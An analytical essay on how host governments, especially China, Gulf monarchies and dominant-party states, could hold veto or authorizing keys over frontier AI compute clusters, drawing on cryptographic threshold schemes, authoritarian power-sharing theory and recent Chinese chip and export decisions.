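# Government vetoes over frontier AI compute in states without separation of powers

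## What is a government's compute key, and what does separation of powers add to it?

Frontier AI compute means the largest clusters of AI chips, which can train or run the most capable models. A government veto over it is the power to stop such a cluster from running a particular job. Since 2024, researchers have proposed that these clusters should run only with the consent of several parties, so that no single company or official can misuse them. The host government, meaning the government of the territory where the cluster stands, is an obvious candidate to be one of those parties.

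Independent courts, an elected legislature and regulators whom ministers cannot dismiss can check how a government uses its veto. In China, the Gulf monarchies and countries that one party has governed for decades, courts, legislatures and regulators largely answer to the ruler, meaning the person or small group with final authority over the state. Such a ruler can refuse computing jobs that threaten their rule and approve any that serve their interests, including jobs for an AI-enabled coup (a seizure of power with the help of AI systems).

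A compute key is a legal, physical or cryptographic power over whether a cluster can run a given job. The keyholder is the person or body that decides how to use the key, and without the keyholder's consent, running the job is illegal or technically impossible.

### Why a few large sites are easy to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for governing AI through hardware on the fact that chips, unlike data, algorithms and finished models, can't be copied. Large clusters are also detectable, their owners can shut users out, their output is easy to measure, and only a few firms make the parts.

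The sites are large. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the capacity of the biggest, the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, followed by Colossus 2 at about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. About one in five of the estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top three could be wrong. Most of the sites Epoch AI tracks are in the United States.

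Satellites can reliably find a site of that size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the threshold at 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The paper adds that the operator, the company that runs the cluster day to day, can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point. Few companies supply the parts for replacement chips. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

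All this holds for the very largest sites but less so for smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI's survey, which looked only for large facilities, located just 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Better algorithms also let smaller clusters reach earlier levels of capability, and developers may learn to split one training run across several buildings. Sastry and colleagues concede both points but reply that the most capable models of any given year will probably still need the most compute, and so will come from a few actors whom a regulator can find.

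### The signing proposal of 2024

The idea of a government key comes from the same paper's discussion of multiparty control. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that process a workload only after verifying cryptographic signatures from all the required parties. The developer would describe the run, and each party would examine the description and sign or refuse. The signatories could include government regulators, independent auditors and an international body. Sastry and colleagues call the scheme speculative and think that only extreme scenarios may justify it.

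They compare it with permissive action links, the locks that require several authorized people to unlock a nuclear weapon. The comparison explains the mechanism well but is less reassuring about rulers. In the United States, these locks stop officers and thieves from using a weapon without the president's authority, but they do not restrain the president.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that multiparty control, which makes it harder for one actor to do something reckless alone, could also put "enormous power in the hands of every party" with a veto. They cite cases in which well-meant veto rights blocked progress towards the goals they were meant to serve, and they warn elsewhere in the paper that compute governance can entrench authoritarian regimes. They also note that a party cannot judge a run without knowing something about it, and that the details may be commercial secrets. A government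 with a key would therefore gain information as well as a veto, unless engineers find a way to prove facts about a run without disclosing the rest.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for feasibility and gives multiparty control of training runs the lowest grade, "speculative", having found no prototype. It also lists as an open question what the chips should do when a signatory does not answer. If silence counts as refusal, a government can block a run without giving a reason.

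Companies can already track some chips. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use a tool that verifies which chips they hold and where, and that the tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would also reveal where chips are without disabling them. Representative Bill Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). So for now, a government that wants a compute key has to rely on law and physical control.

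### Keys that stop a job and keys that start one

The rule for counting signatures determines whether a key is a veto key, which can only stop a job, or an authorizing key, which lets its holder start one without anyone else's consent.

Suppose *n* parties hold keys and a job needs *t* signatures. A group of *k* parties can start the job if *k* is at least *t*. It can block the job if fewer than *t* parties remain outside the group, which means *k* is at least *n* − *t* + 1. If there are five keyholders and all five must sign, each has a veto. If three of the five must sign, no party can start or block the job alone, and blocking it takes three refusals. If only one must sign, every party holds an authorizing key.

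Cryptographers choose between these rules according to which risk they want to avoid. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) recommends a rule of *t* out of *n* for a company whose employees must jointly approve large purchases, so that no one employee can block a purchase. Designers of compute controls face the same choice. Ansari cites one proposal under which an operating licence would need approval from all of a defined set of governments, or from only a majority of them, in which case no single government would have a veto.

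The counting rule can also mislead. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (2026) sets a strict test, which requires that no participant or component ever hold enough material to authorize alone, from setup onwards. A secure box that stores the complete key fails this test, even if it normally waits for several approvals, because whoever breaks into the box can sign for everyone. The paper is not about AI chips, but the same problem applies to them. If a ministry houses the server that assembles the signatures, it may be able to authorize alone, even though its key is meant to give it only a veto.

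*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes signed compute licences that carry a budget and an expiry date and that the chip checks locally. Once a government has signed such a licence, it cannot stop the job by withholding its signature until the licence is due for renewal. To stop the job sooner, it has to send someone to do so in person.

### What the host controls without any key

A host government can always send someone to the data centre. It grants the land and operating licences, regulates or owns the electricity grid, and commands the police. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), governments may also have legal powers to make companies disclose data or alter operations. Losing cooling or transformers can take a large cluster offline.

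A formal key therefore adds little except precision to a host's ability to stop a cluster. Cutting the power stops every tenant's work at once and makes the news, whereas withholding a signature stops one job and may go unnoticed. A veto key can only block jobs, but a host with physical control can also have police order engineers to start one. Whether this works depends on whether the chips need signatures from people the police cannot reach.

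Under the territorial principle of international law, a state has jurisdiction over what happens on its soil, but *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the state's actual control depends on its enforcement power, existing agreements and the cooperation of companies. Those companies may also answer to another state. In a dataset of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, US companies operated 18% of the projects by number and 48% by investment value. These figures rely on public announcements up to 2024 and probably undercount China, so they give only an order of magnitude.

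A host government's bargaining power grows after construction. Raymond Vernon described this pattern in 1971 for foreign mining and oil companies and called it the obsolescing bargain. Before investing, a company can choose among countries, so governments offer it favourable terms. Once the company has put its money into a mine it cannot move, the government can raise taxes, add conditions or seize the mine. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) illustrates the pattern with Chilean copper. When Chile nationalized the industry in 1971, the American company Anaconda, which had built no alliances in Chile, received nothing. Its competitor Kennecott, which had built alliances in Chile and abroad, recovered nearly the full value of its investments.

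Brookings applies a similar idea to data centres, expecting that states that host American AI infrastructure may gain leverage over American decisions because moving out would cost so much. But Vernon's theory has a mixed record. Eden and colleagues report that it did poorly in manufacturing, especially in high technology, where companies kept their bargaining power by continuing to supply new investment that the host wanted. International investment agreements now also protect investors from forced renegotiation, according to *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain*.

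A data centre resembles a mine in its land, buildings and grid connection, and a high-technology factory in its chips, which age fast. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continues, a cluster that sets the record today will have an eighth of the record capacity in 21 months. A host that seizes a cluster therefore still needs its foreign suppliers to keep it at the frontier. The shift in bargaining power strengthens the veto more than the power to authorize, because a host can stop a job without anyone's help, though refusing may send the next investment elsewhere.

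### One refused training run

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an operator in a parliamentary democracy wants to start a three-month training run. The law lets the minister refuse a run only if it poses a serious risk to public safety, and the minister refuses.

The head of the AI regulator has assessed the same run and publishes her finding that it is safe. She has a fixed term, and the minister cannot dismiss her for an unwelcome opinion. The operator challenges the refusal in court. The court asks the minister for reasons, compares them with the law and the regulator's finding, and may quash the refusal and order a fresh decision. If the law itself is the problem, the legislature can narrow the grounds for refusal or give the key to somebody else.

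In the United States, the Commerce Department can allow or block exports of advanced chips without asking Congress. Two senators, one from each party, have proposed a bill that would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

None of this guarantees a good decision. The court may uphold a foolish refusal, and a year-long lawsuit may ruin the operator's plans even if the operator wins. But separation of powers forces the minister to justify both refusals and approvals to people he does not control. If he approves a dangerous run because it helps his own party, the regulator can object in public and an opponent may be able to sue. Sastry and colleagues recommend safeguards for any compute control, including judicial review, inspectors general, whistleblower protections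 and public reports, and all of these depend on people the minister does not control.

If we remove these institutions, starting with the regulator's secure tenure, she must agree with the minister or lose her post. The operator can still go to court, but the only official assessment of the risk is now the minister's, and judges often defer to officials on technical questions.

Without an independent court, the law still lists the permitted grounds for refusal, but nobody can make the minister follow them. The operator can lobby legislators, who can embarrass the minister and change the rules for future runs but will seldom get the refused run approved.

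Without an independent legislature, the ruler writes the law, applies it and hears complaints about it. Restoring an independent court alone would not help much, because a ruler who loses a case can soon rewrite the statute. The operator has roughly the same leverage Kennecott had: allies, perhaps a treaty claim, and future investment it can withhold. These may be worth a lot of money to the operator, but they don't protect the public when the operator and the ruler both want the same dangerous run.

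The missing figure in that last situation is an independent keyholder, one whom the ruler cannot appoint, remove, punish or bypass at low cost.

### Three kinds of state

A party-state is a state whose offices are legally or practically subordinate to one ruling party. China is the most important one for compute. Its courts, legislature and ministries all work under the leadership of the Communist Party, so only other senior party members can restrain the top leader.

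In the Gulf monarchies, authority belongs to a ruling family, and the monarch appoints ministers and judges. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia stand out because both reached agreements with the United States in May 2025 to build frontier AI data centres. Within each country, the ruler's senior relatives are best placed to restrain him, though the foreign governments and companies that supply his chips can also do so.

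In a dominant-party system, one party wins multiparty elections for decades, as in Singapore since 1959 or in Mexico until 2000. Courts may decide commercial disputes professionally, and the ruling party can in principle lose. Malaysia's governing coalition lost in 2018, after more than sixty years in power.

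## When can anyone bind a ruler who appoints every keyholder?

A government could issue several keys to a cluster, for instance to a ministry, a court, the operator, the army and a university. Even if the rules require the keyholders' consent, the ruler needs it in practice only if enough of them can refuse him.

### How many keys the ruler commands

As before, a job needs *t* of *n* signatures. If *r* keyholders sign or refuse on the ruler's orders, whatever their job titles, he can start a job alone when *r* is at least *t* and block one alone when *r* is at least *n* − *t* + 1. With five keyholders, this gives:

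| Keyholders the ruler commands | Three of five must sign | Four of five must sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | can neither start nor block alone | can neither start nor block alone |
| 2 | can neither start nor block alone | can block |
| 3 | can start and block | can block |
| 4 or 5 | can start and block | can start and block |

With *n* keys, the number needed to start a job and the number needed to block one always add up to *n* + 1. Requiring one more signature therefore means the ruler needs one more key to start a job alone and one fewer to block it. If the aim is to prevent misuse by the ruler, this is a good trade, because a host government can already stop jobs by cutting the power. But it also makes it easier for everyone else to block legitimate jobs.

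Keyholders who are too few to block a job may have no influence. *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025) defines a null player as one who belongs to no minimal winning coalition. A minimal winning coalition is a group that can pass a decision but could not if any member left. If three of five keyholders must sign and the ruler commands three, we can treat him as a single player with three votes. The other two are then null players, and no outcome depends on their votes.

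A ruler who appoints all five keyholders and can count on their obedience controls all five keys, whatever the value of *t*. The choice of *t* matters only if some appointees can refuse him.

### Keyholders who want what the ruler wants

Even a keyholder who is free to refuse may not want to. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a veto player as a person or body who must agree before the status quo can change. It shows that some veto players make no difference to the outcome because other players "absorb" them.

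Suppose the jobs run on a cluster are rated from 0 to 10 for danger, and the current limit is 2. The ruler would like a limit of 8 and an auditor would like 4, and each prefers limits closer to their own ideal. The ruler would accept any increase. The auditor would accept a limit up to 6, which is as far from her ideal as the current limit is. They can therefore agree on any limit between 2 and 6.

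A minister whose ideal is 6 would accept anything up to 10, so giving him a veto would not change the range of possible agreements. His veto is absorbed because his ideal lies between the ruler's and the auditor's. A second auditor whose ideal is 3 would accept nothing above 4, so her veto would narrow the range.

The rule also holds when the parties disagree about several issues at once. If a new veto player rejected a change that all the others wanted, we could draw a boundary separating the newcomer's ideal from all of theirs, so that ideal couldn't lie among them.

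Tsebelis gives an example from France, where government ordinances need the president's signature. This requirement adds no constraint when the president belongs to the parliamentary majority, but it did when President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority and refused to sign its ordinances. The majority then had to introduce the same measures as ordinary bills, which he could not veto.

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, counts only one veto player in dominant-party systems. By the same logic, he would count one instead of three if a single disciplined party held the US House, Senate and presidency.

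Tsebelis wrote about legislation, but his rule applies directly to compute. If five ministries share the ruler's aims, their five keys provide no more of a check than one. The rule assumes that a veto player can refuse, so it does not cover an official who disagrees with the ruler but signs because she fears dismissal. Whether an official shares the ruler's aims also depends on what is being trained. A security chief may agree with the ruler about every ordinary training run and still object to a system designed to replace the security service. We therefore need to know when someone who disagrees with a ruler can safely say so.

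### Sharing benefits is not sharing power

Every ruler depends on a ruling coalition, the allies whose support he needs to stay in office, and usually rewards them with money, jobs or influence. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, argue that such rewards amount to power-sharing only if the recipients can punish the ruler for taking them back. They call rewards without that protection "pure spoils transfers".

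In oil-rich states of the Arabian Peninsula such as Saudi Arabia, citizens receive well-paid public jobs and in return give up political organization. The jobs are valuable, but they give citizens no way to hold the ruler to the bargain. Even with a salary, a staff and a cryptographic key, a seat on a compute board would be the same kind of gift if the ruler could withdraw it without consequences.

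Meng and colleagues distinguish two ways to impose consequences on a ruler. The first is institutional. A ruler can give others control over decisions he needs, so that taking it back requires effort. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the English Parliament approved budgets that lapsed after a year, so the Crown had to return to Parliament annually for money. A compute licence that expires after a month would put the ruler in a similar position, provided the chips stop working when nobody renews it.

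A ruler can also let a third party, such as a court, enforce the bargain. Authoritarian rulers sometimes obey courts, because the appearance of law attracts investment and makes their rule look legitimate. Courts are more effective when they answer to someone other than the ruler. For decades, the Democratic Party ran the states of the American South as one-party regimes. Their governments had not created the US Supreme Court and could not abolish it. When the court struck down whites-only primaries in *Smith v. Allwright* in 1944, openly defying it would have done those states too much harm.

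Most authoritarian rulers face no such outside court, which leads to what Meng and colleagues call a Catch-22. A ruler can close the high court or fill it with loyalists, dismiss party leaders and override term limits. Where he can do these things easily, nobody believes him when he promises to respect an institution, because it is too weak to punish him for breaking his word. In Sudan in 2019, the military promised elections within 39 months, but no institution could hold it to that promise. An independent compute commission created by decree has the same weakness if another decree can abolish it.

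When institutions are very strong, a small concession may give the other side enough influence to demand a larger one, and a ruler who foresees this may refuse to make the first.

The second way to punish a ruler for breaking a bargain is by force. A defence minister with direct access to senior officers can threaten a coup if the ruler tries to dismiss him. In Iraq, the Kurds had a militia, so Baghdad risked a fight if it broke its agreements on regional autonomy. But anyone who can defend a bargain by force can usually also attack the ruler. The same militia, together with an established regional government, helped the Kurds become nearly independent when Baghdad was weak after the wars of 1991 and 2003.

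This trade-off depends on what a compute key lets its holder do, though Meng and colleagues do not discuss the case. Someone who holds a veto key can stop a job but can't use the cluster to seize power, so a ruler has less to fear from sharing a veto key than from sharing command of troops. For the same reason, a veto key doesn't help its holder much if the police come to take it away. An authorizing key might help, since its holder could run jobs against the ruler, but few rulers would hand one over.

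### Why a ruler would agree

Meng and colleagues identify three conditions under which a self-interested ruler shares power.

First, the other side must be able to punish the ruler if he refuses, either by revolting or by leaving with something valuable. Medieval merchants could hide their wealth from the king, so many monarchs granted towns charters and seats in parliament in return for taxes on trade. An engineer or a chip supplier has some of this power if the ruler can't replace them, but a civil servant who looks after a signing device has almost none.

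Second, the other side must be willing to leave the ruler in place once he has shared power. Scholars of postcolonial Africa disagree about how often this happens. Philip Roessler assumes that rulers can't make credible promises even to rivals they bring into government. In his account, the rivals expect betrayal and use their new positions to plan coups, so sharing power leads to conflict. Anne Meng argues that some concessions prevent a ruler from gaining more power later, which makes his promises believable and his government stable. Jack Paine suggests that both patterns occur, and that failures are more common in countries that had large states before colonization because they inherited deeper hostilities.

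Third, the ruler must prefer the bargain to keeping unlimited control. He may refuse even if sharing power would keep him in office for life, because he would have to give up much of what makes office attractive. He may prefer ten years of unlimited control, followed by a serious risk of overthrow, to thirty years of shared power. A ruler who expects AI to make him far more powerful has a strong reason to keep every key to the compute.

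### How large the threat has to be

Boix and Svolik's *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* models the first condition mathematically. The ruler holds a share λ of all political power, and many local notables hold the rest. Anyone who wants to govern needs a coalition with at least a share κ. If λ is smaller than κ, the ruler must recruit allies, and he recruits only enough to supply the missing κ − λ.

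Let λ be 0.35 and κ be 0.60. The ruler then needs allies who hold 0.25. The notables outside his coalition hold 0.40, so to govern without him they need another 0.20 from his allies. This means 80% of the allies must defect. In general, the fraction who must defect is (2κ − 1)/(κ − λ).

A weaker ruler is easier to replace. If the ruler's strength, λ, is 0.20, he needs allies with a combined strength of 0.40, and a rebellion succeeds if half of them defect. If λ is 0.40, he needs allies with a combined strength of only 0.20, and a rebellion succeeds only if all of them defect.

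If the ruler's share exceeds 0.40, no rebellion can succeed, because everyone else combined holds less than the required 0.60. The model therefore assumes that λ is smaller than 1 − κ, so that a government without the ruler is possible. A ruler with a share of 0.50 would still need allies, but they could not replace him. The ruler in the example is only five percentage points below the 0.40 threshold, and any technology that does the work of his allies could take him past it.

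Each ally then decides whether to join a challenger, who promises a reward to those who do. Allies who stay loyal receive a benefit *b* if the ruler survives and nothing if he falls. Those who join a failed rebellion suffer a punishment *r* (here *r* no longer stands for the number of keys). Since plots are secret, each ally has a slightly different impression of the challenger's offer and can't be sure what the others will do. In equilibrium, an ally rebels if the offer looks better than (*b* + *r*) times the fraction of allies who must defect for the rebellion to succeed.

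Suppose the benefit *b* and the punishment are both worth 1. In the example with 80%, an ally rebels only for an offer above 1.6. If the ruler stops paying his allies, *b* falls to zero and an offer above 0.8 is enough. Cheating therefore makes rebellion more likely, which deters the ruler. He can offset this by raising the punishment to 3, because a cheated ally then needs an offer above 2.4.

### What institutions add to the threat

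Boix and Svolik then add a council, parliament or party to the model to solve an information problem. The government has benefits to share in good times and none in a crisis. Only the ruler knows which is the case, so when he says there is nothing to share, his allies can't tell whether he is lying. To deter lies, they must threaten to rebel whenever he shares nothing, and so they sometimes overthrow a ruler who was telling the truth.

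A council that regularly examines the accounts removes this uncertainty. The allies then need to rebel only if the ruler actually cheats or stops the council from doing its work. This also makes the bargain more valuable to the ruler, because an honest ruler no longer risks his position in every crisis.

The size of the effect depends on δ, the weight the ruler puts on the next period compared with the present one. Consider a case where good and bad times are equally likely, the allies receive a quarter of the benefits in good times, and a rebellion against a ruler who cheats succeeds half the time. By the model's formulas, he keeps the bargain without a council only if δ is at least 0.67, while with a council 0.57 is enough. A ruler whose δ falls between these values would cheat without a council but keep his promises with one.

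If the chance of a successful rebellion falls to one in ten, the two thresholds rise to 0.91 and 0.87, and the council helps only with unusually patient rulers. If a rebellion cannot succeed, both thresholds reach 1 and the council makes no difference.

Roger Myerson's theory, which Meng and colleagues also review, gives institutions a larger role. In a court or parliament, the ruler's supporters all learn about a violation and know that the others have too. This helps them act together, so a ruler who mistreats one of them has to face all of them. Boix and Svolik doubt that shared expectations count for much when a failed plot can get people killed, and they put more weight on who holds power and what each side can gain. Threats that work don't have to be carried out, so the dispute is hard to settle with evidence.

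Neither theory was written about compute keys, but both suggest that a record of every signature could serve part of the council's purpose if all the ruler's main allies could read it, not just his own office. The allies could then see whether he had forced a job through without the necessary consent. They would still have to punish him themselves, and would act only if the violation threatened them. The bargain in these models protects the people who share in it, and the public may not be among them.

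### Evidence from legislatures, Moscow and Mexico

In the working-paper version of their study, Boix and Svolik compare dictatorships with and without a legislature since 1950. Leaders with a legislature stayed in office for an average of 8.47 years, and those without one for 6.06 years. Leaders without a legislature were roughly three times as likely to lose office through a coup or revolt. The link between legislatures and fewer coups remained after Boix and Svolik controlled for national income, economic growth and other differences between countries.

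This fits the theory but does not prove it, because stability may also lead to legislatures if secure leaders find them easier to tolerate. The evidence on the balance of power is also mixed. Dictators were less likely to create a legislature in countries that export only a few products, where a ruler can control the economy with fewer allies. But oil exports alone had no clear effect, although oil seems an obvious source of independent power. Legislatures became more common after the Cold War, when many dictators lost the foreign support that had made domestic allies less necessary.

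The Soviet Politburo, the Communist Party's highest decision-making committee, is a better test of what written rules can do. From 1919 until the purges of 1936 to 1938, its members generally followed formal rules on membership, agendas and decisions. By then, Stalin had enough power to govern without them. The rules hardly changed, but he made the important decisions with a group of four to eight people he chose, often late at night and without records.

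As Stalin's health declined and he spent more time away from Moscow, the other Soviet leaders began to hold regular meetings again, with set agendas and procedures. They met formally 39 times in 1950, 38 times in 1951 and 42 times in 1952. After his death in 1953, they restored collective leadership. In 1957, several members of the leadership tried to remove his successor, Khrushchev, partly because they feared he was preparing to eliminate them politically. They failed, but nobody could have made such an attempt against Stalin after the purges.

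Mexico shows how rules can take hold when no one is strong enough to ignore them. In the first four decades after independence in 1821, the country had more than fifty presidents, about one every nine months. After the assassination of Álvaro Obregón, the dominant political figure of the 1920s, no remaining strongman could easily seize power. In 1929, Plutarco Elías Calles, who then led the government, united the regional leaders and parties in a single national party. About a quarter of the army rebelled and lost in what was the last such uprising.

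From 1934, Mexico's presidents left office after six years. They had great influence over the choice of a successor but had to respect the interests of the party, the unions and the state governments. Beatriz Magaloni argues that such regimes last because the party controls careers, which gives ambitious politicians a reason to wait their turn.

This balance may not last. *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik 2009) models a ruler who can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense, while they try to deter him by threatening a coup. The threat still works in a "contested" dictatorship, but not in an "established" one, where the ruler has become too strong. A keyholder who is independent in the ruler's first year may therefore have lost that independence by the tenth, even if the law has not changed.

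### Five questions about any keyholder

Together, these theories suggest five questions to ask about anyone who might hold a compute key.

1. Who appoints the keyholder? A ruler who makes the appointment will probably choose somebody who shares his aims, and Tsebelis's rule then applies.
2. Who can remove the keyholder? A fixed term helps only if the ruler can't shorten it, abolish the post or rewrite the law.
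3. Who can punish the keyholder? An official whom the ruler can't dismiss may still fear prosecution, the loss of a pension or harm to her family.
4. Who can bypass the keyholder? The ruler may change the number of signatures required, control the server that collects them or move the job to another cluster.
5. What would a violation cost the ruler, and who would make him pay? The cost may be a coup, the loss of investment or an end to chip deliveries.

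Who appoints a keyholder matters less than what the ruler can do if she refuses him. US presidents appoint Supreme Court justices but can't dismiss one who rules against them. An appointee can restrain a ruler if removing, punishing or bypassing her would harm him more than running the blocked computing job would benefit him.

So a keyholder's independence depends partly on what the ruler stands to gain from the run. A threat to withdraw investment may make him accept a refusal of an ordinary commercial run, but it may not if he believes the run will keep him in power for life. If the run would give him control over the people who could punish him, they can deter him only until it succeeds.

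A ruler might appoint five keyholders, four of whom must sign before a computing job can start: a minister, the head of the security service, the director of a state-owned operator, a judge with a ten-year term and a general whose troops guard the capital. The first three follow orders. The judge disagrees with the ruler, but the ruler can end her term by decree and nobody would punish him for it. Only the general is safe from dismissal, because removing him could provoke a mutiny. The ruler therefore controls four keys and can start any job he likes.

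If all five must sign, the general alone can stop a job he opposes, but his refusal will stand only while the ruler fears a mutiny more than he wants the job to run. A general that powerful could also use his troops to take the other four keys.

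## Who controls frontier compute in China, and who can overrule them?

Under the constitution, the National People's Congress could overrule any ministry that controls frontier compute, but it has never voted down a bill that the leadership put to it. The constitution makes it the highest organ of state power and lets it remove the president, the premier and the head of the Supreme People's Court. Its nearly 3,000 deputies meet for about a week a year. The Three Gorges Dam went ahead even though about a third of deputies opposed it or abstained in 1992.

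Between sessions, a Standing Committee of about 170 members passes most laws. It also has the power to interpret the constitution, so no court can strike down a statute.

The Congress does so little with its powers because it is subject to the leadership of the Communist Party. Since a 2018 amendment, Article 1 of the constitution has described that leadership as the defining feature of Chinese socialism. In its charter, the party claims leadership over the government, the army and civil society in every part of the country.

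### How the party directs ministries, courts and companies

The State Council, China's cabinet, runs the ministries. A 2024 revision of its governing law requires it to carry out the decisions of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Party commissions set policy for whole fields. Xi Jinping, the party leader, chairs the cybersecurity commission. Its office is the same organization as the Cyberspace Administration of China, which registers AI services. In 2023 the party created a commission for science and technology and made the Ministry of Science and Technology its secretariat. A ministry official who refused a computing job might therefore be refusing the commission she works for.

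Party regulations from 2019 place the courts under political-legal committees, which also supervise the police, the prosecutors and the state security service. The constitution bars administrative bodies, social organizations and individuals from interfering with judges, but that list does not mention the party.

A minister or judge who held a compute key would therefore have little independence. The party selects both, can move them to other posts, and can have its discipline inspectors detain them for months without access to a lawyer. It can also bypass them by having a commission make the decision. Only senior party figures or generals might be able to punish Xi for bypassing a minister or judge.

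Companies also have legal duties to the state. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give the police and state security agencies technical support, and the Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate when these agencies need data for an investigation. Another law lets the state requisition private property, presumably including data centres, once it has ordered a defence mobilization.

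None of these laws mentions training runs. They limit the duty to lawful requests, but an operator who thought a request unlawful would have to argue this before a court that answers to the same party committee as the security agency.

### Which offices decide about data centres, chips and models

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, oversees large projects. Together with the cyberspace, industry and energy authorities, it chose the regional hubs where China wants to concentrate its data centres. Provinces and cities supply land, power and money.

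Companies such as Alibaba and Huawei run many of the clusters. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes a National Integrated Computing Network that is meant to pool the capacity of public and private data centres. If this network ever schedules frontier jobs, whoever runs it will have something close to the power to authorize them, because the scheduler determines which jobs get chips.

Several offices share responsibility for chips. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has asked large companies to explain why they buy foreign chips, customs officers can stop shipments, and the Ministry of Commerce controls exports of technology.

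The Cyberspace Administration deals with finished AI products. In July 2026 it announced the registration of seven AI services that run on phones, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所. It also reported action against more than 14,000 AI products that broke its rules. Registration covers what a company offers to the public, so a laboratory can train a model without it. China has no general AI law yet, though the NDRC said that month that it wanted to speed up work on one.

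None of these rules therefore requires a Chinese company to get state approval for a specific large training run in China. The state instead exercises its power over compute by deciding which chips companies may buy, who may own them and what may leave the country.

### The order against foreign chips

In November 2025, Reuters reported that the authorities had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. According to Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers*, projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide the others case by case. One project in a northwestern province stopped before construction began. Most Chinese data centres have received some state money, so the order could affect most of the industry.

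The public learned of the order from two people who spoke to Reuters. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua noted that it remained unclear which agencies had issued the order and whether it applied nationwide. With no published text, a developer had no official justification to contest. Chinese courts also can't hear suits against orders of general application, so a developer would have to wait for a decision about its own project before suing. Even a successful suit would not oblige the state to keep funding the project.

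### Ten thousand chips each

Nvidia's H200 is an older but still powerful AI chip. When the US government approved its export to China in January 2026, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million, nearly three times Nvidia's stock. Chinese officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary. They also told customs agents not to let the chips in, according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia's H200 Chips*, which relays a Reuters report. The officials gave no reasons and did not say whether the instructions amounted to a formal ban.

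By August the authorities had partly relented. ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 H200s, a tenth of what each may buy, according to Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, which cites the Financial Times. The authorities wanted the two companies to train better models, but they also wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, so they told the companies to send further orders to Hong Kong, where neither had a data centre.

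These accounts do not name the office that made either decision. In January the companies had only a spoken instruction, which is hard to challenge in court. A company could in theory sue customs for holding its goods, but it would still depend on the same state for its next data centre and its next product registration.

An import permit gives the state cruder control than a compute key. The state can use it to decide how many chips a company has and where they are, but not to control individual jobs once the chips are running. But a permit needs no special hardware, and the state can use it before a cluster exists.

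### The sale of Manus

Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, had moved from China to Singapore when Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. ChinaTalk (2026) reports that the Ministry of Commerce reviewed the sale first, and that the National Development and Reform Commission then led a security review that forced the parties to reverse it.

ChinaTalk describes the power behind this decision as investment review authority. Under China's Foreign Investment Law, officials conducting such a review assess whether an investment affects national security, and their decision is final. If the NDRC acted under that law, its legal ground was national security, and neither Meta nor Manus could appeal to a Chinese court.

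Of the three decisions, this one had the clearest legal basis and left the companies the least room to resist. The state still had power over Manus after the company moved its headquarters abroad.

### Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48. It includes a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. It also requires exporters to register exports of these technologies, a duty that took effect the same day. Under the draft, companies could not export six of the AI technologies at all and would need a licence for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's guide, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

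A model's core technology, including its weights (the numbers that training produces) and source code, would need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or some other respect.

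ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, had passed the second threshold, and more will follow. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

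The third condition gives officials the most freedom because the draft doesn't specify whose ranking counts, and rankings often differ. A model that is weak overall could need a licence because it is popular or cheap to train.

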